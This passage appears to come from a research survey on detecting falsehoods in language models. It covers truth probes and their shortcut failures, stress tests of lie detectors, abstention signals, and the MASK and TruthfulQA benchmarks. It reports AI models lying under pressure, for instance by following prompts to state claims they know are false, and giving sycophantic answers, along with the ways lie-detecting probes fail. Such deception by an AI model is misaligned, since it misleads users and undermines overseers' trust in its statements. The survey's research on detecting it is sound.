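Probes could still remove some of the 60 errors that pass our filter, but they would also remove true answers. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.77 might flag half of the false answers and 15% of the true ones. It would remove 30 false answers and 108 true ones, and 4.7% of the remaining answers would be false.

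Tan and colleagues propose giving the answer to a second model and training another probe on that model's activations (last row of the table). This can work because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B's error was self-consistent.

The second model's advantage may also come from greater factual knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions, a probe on its own activations detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.869, and combining the two gave no further improvement. Someone who can run the larger model could use it to answer the question instead.

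### Do probes detect truth?

Early results suggested that models might have a general truth signal that a probe could read on any topic. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small classifiers on models' activations for true and false statements. The classifiers also worked on subjects left out of their training, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Also in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues, working without labels, added "True" or "False" to each statement and searched the activations for a direction along which the two versions had opposite values. But when Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with negated statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

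Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven question sets and tested each probe on the other sets. Probes carried over fairly well between three sets of general factual questions, including SimpleQA, but not to biology or mathematics. Even a probe trained on six sets didn't work well on the seventh. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every tested method performed no better than chance on new data.

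Probes may learn shortcuts. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can score well by measuring length, then fail on questions where length is unrelated to correctness. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was correct. They used each word equally often with right and wrong answers, so the probe couldn't predict this from an answer's length alone.

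They trained on TriviaQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On one new question set, the AUROC was 0.68–0.74, compared with 0.61–0.69 for ordinary probes. On PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, it was 0.57–0.68, compared with 0.54–0.64. That is an improvement, but 0.57 is barely better than chance. (On PopQA the models often asked for clarification, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.)

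Probes look more promising in larger models, at least for simple statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of data, including these sycophantic answers, worked well on all of them.

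This result seems to conflict with the failure of mixed training in the study by Azizian and colleagues, but Ying and colleagues included training examples of the kind they tested, while Azizian and colleagues left them out. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven sets, it performed only slightly worse than probes trained separately for each set. A probe can therefore cover many kinds of falsehood if its training includes examples of each, but developers can't count on it to catch a new kind.

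### Truth or obedience?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other things that probes might track instead of truth. They had models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the characters' false answers with the true answers of the ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the two well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

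In another test, the right answer broke an instruction and the wrong one followed it. When asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered either "(13)" or "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful than the right one.

The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts, including cases where the prompt required a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the characters, even when the true and false answers followed the same prompt. It also scored 1.00 on the test with brackets, but they had designed its training so that it would pass that test. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for shortcuts, yet scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

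Even the new probe's success has limited relevance to falsehoods that a model normally repeats. Von Klinski and colleagues removed every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. They also define a lie as a statement that contradicts the assistant's usual answer, so if that answer is false, a detector that is perfect by their definition would not flag it.

Activations can also help a model decide whether to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models both answerable questions and questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary information. Before each model generated anything, they compared its scores for the most likely first token of an answer and of an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable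 ones.

A small classifier trained on selected activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often and needlessly abstained much less often. But these questions, like those in AbstentionBench, don't test whether a model can recognize that it never learned a fact.

### Errors and lies

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact or because it has the fact but states something else. MASK, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tries to distinguish these cases. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to convince someone. A model's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to mislead. The researchers write scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, rather than measuring intent.

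Each of the 1,500 examples concerns one checkable claim. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, which creates a reason to misstate the claim. An invented example is a request to write a press release for HBO that credits the network with first airing *Homeland*. The tester then asks a neutral question about the claim three times, and adds two indirect questions if the claim is yes-or-no. If the answers conflict, the tester treats the model as having no belief about the claim. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and software compares the results.

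Honesty depends on whether the statement matches the belief, and accuracy on whether the belief matches the truth, which is Showtime:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showtime | Showtime | yes | yes |
| Showtime | HBO | yes | no |
| HBO | HBO | no | yes |
| HBO | Showtime | no | no |

In the third row, the model repeats a falsehood with certainty, and MASK scores it as honest. In the fourth, MASK scores a true statement as a lie. Simhi and colleagues use "dishonest" more loosely, for any answer that conflicts with what the model knows. That would include the Arctic fox example, although a prompt asking for accuracy gives a model no reason to deceive anyone.

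Among the ten models from 2025 or earlier in the main list, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. As another check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

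Accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Part of that fall may come from the definition of honesty, under which a model can lie only if it has a consistent belief. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more opportunities to lie. In a forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers write that other versions of the score gave slightly weaker correlations. They are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

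The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evading a question counts as much as telling the truth, and a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 73%, although no model was explicitly honest on more than 46% of the examples.

Newer models have had higher honesty rates on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that summarizes an Anthropic report, gives rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompts to make claims it knows to be false.

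Many of MASK's pressure prompts are instructions, so it partly measures whether a model refuses to write something false on request. A plain factual question applies no such pressure, so a model can score high on MASK and still make many confident errors in ordinary use.

### Falsehoods learned from people

A model can repeat a misconception it has read many times, such as the belief that humans use only 10% of their brains, however the question is worded. It can do so without being pressured and without showing doubt, unlike when it guesses Peter Lund's birthday.

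Lin, Hilton and Evans created TruthfulQA in 2022 to test for such misconceptions. At first, larger models did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often, but Ren and colleagues note that still larger models have since reversed this trend. They object to treating TruthfulQA as a test of honesty, since a model can improve its score by learning more facts. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is honest by MASK's definition but is marked wrong on TruthfulQA.

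Scores on TruthfulQA also don't show which of a model's other beliefs are false, because the people who wrote the test could include only misconceptions they already recognized.

### Which measure can detect which falsehood?

The table lists the main cases. The first has two versions because a model that knows a fact may contradict it by mistake or under pressure.

| Case | Example | What can detect it | What this misses |
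|---|---|---|---|
| Fact known, contradicted by mistake | "Arctic fox" as Greenland's national animal | Rewording the question, or a probe | Errors that recur under other wordings |
| Fact known, contradicted under pressure | A false press release about *Homeland* | A neutral question about the same fact, as in MASK | Models with no consistent belief |
| Fact unknown and asserted | A made-up birthday | Repeated sampling, or a classifier that decides when to abstain | Guesses that come out the same every time |
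| Falsehood consistently believed | A common misconception | Comparison with evidence from outside the model | Errors in that evidence, and facts that no source covers |

In the first three cases, the model's answers often differ between wordings, between samples, or between neutral questioning and pressure. When the model's parameters consistently encode a falsehood, all of these answers agree. Repeating the question makes the falsehood look better supported, although each new answer comes from the same parameters.

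Probes are a partial exception, because people label their training examples using outside evidence. But a probe assesses a new answer using only the model's activations, and those for a learned falsehood may look much like those for a learned fact. The probes that Tan and colleagues tested detected self-consistent errors better than chance. Some of those errors may have been stable guesses rather than learned misconceptions, and the study doesn't separate the two.

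Evidence from outside the model, such as a reference work, an official record or a new measurement, can catch the falsehood. A second model can also help if it was trained on different text, but two models trained on thousands of repetitions of the same misconception will probably both repeat it.
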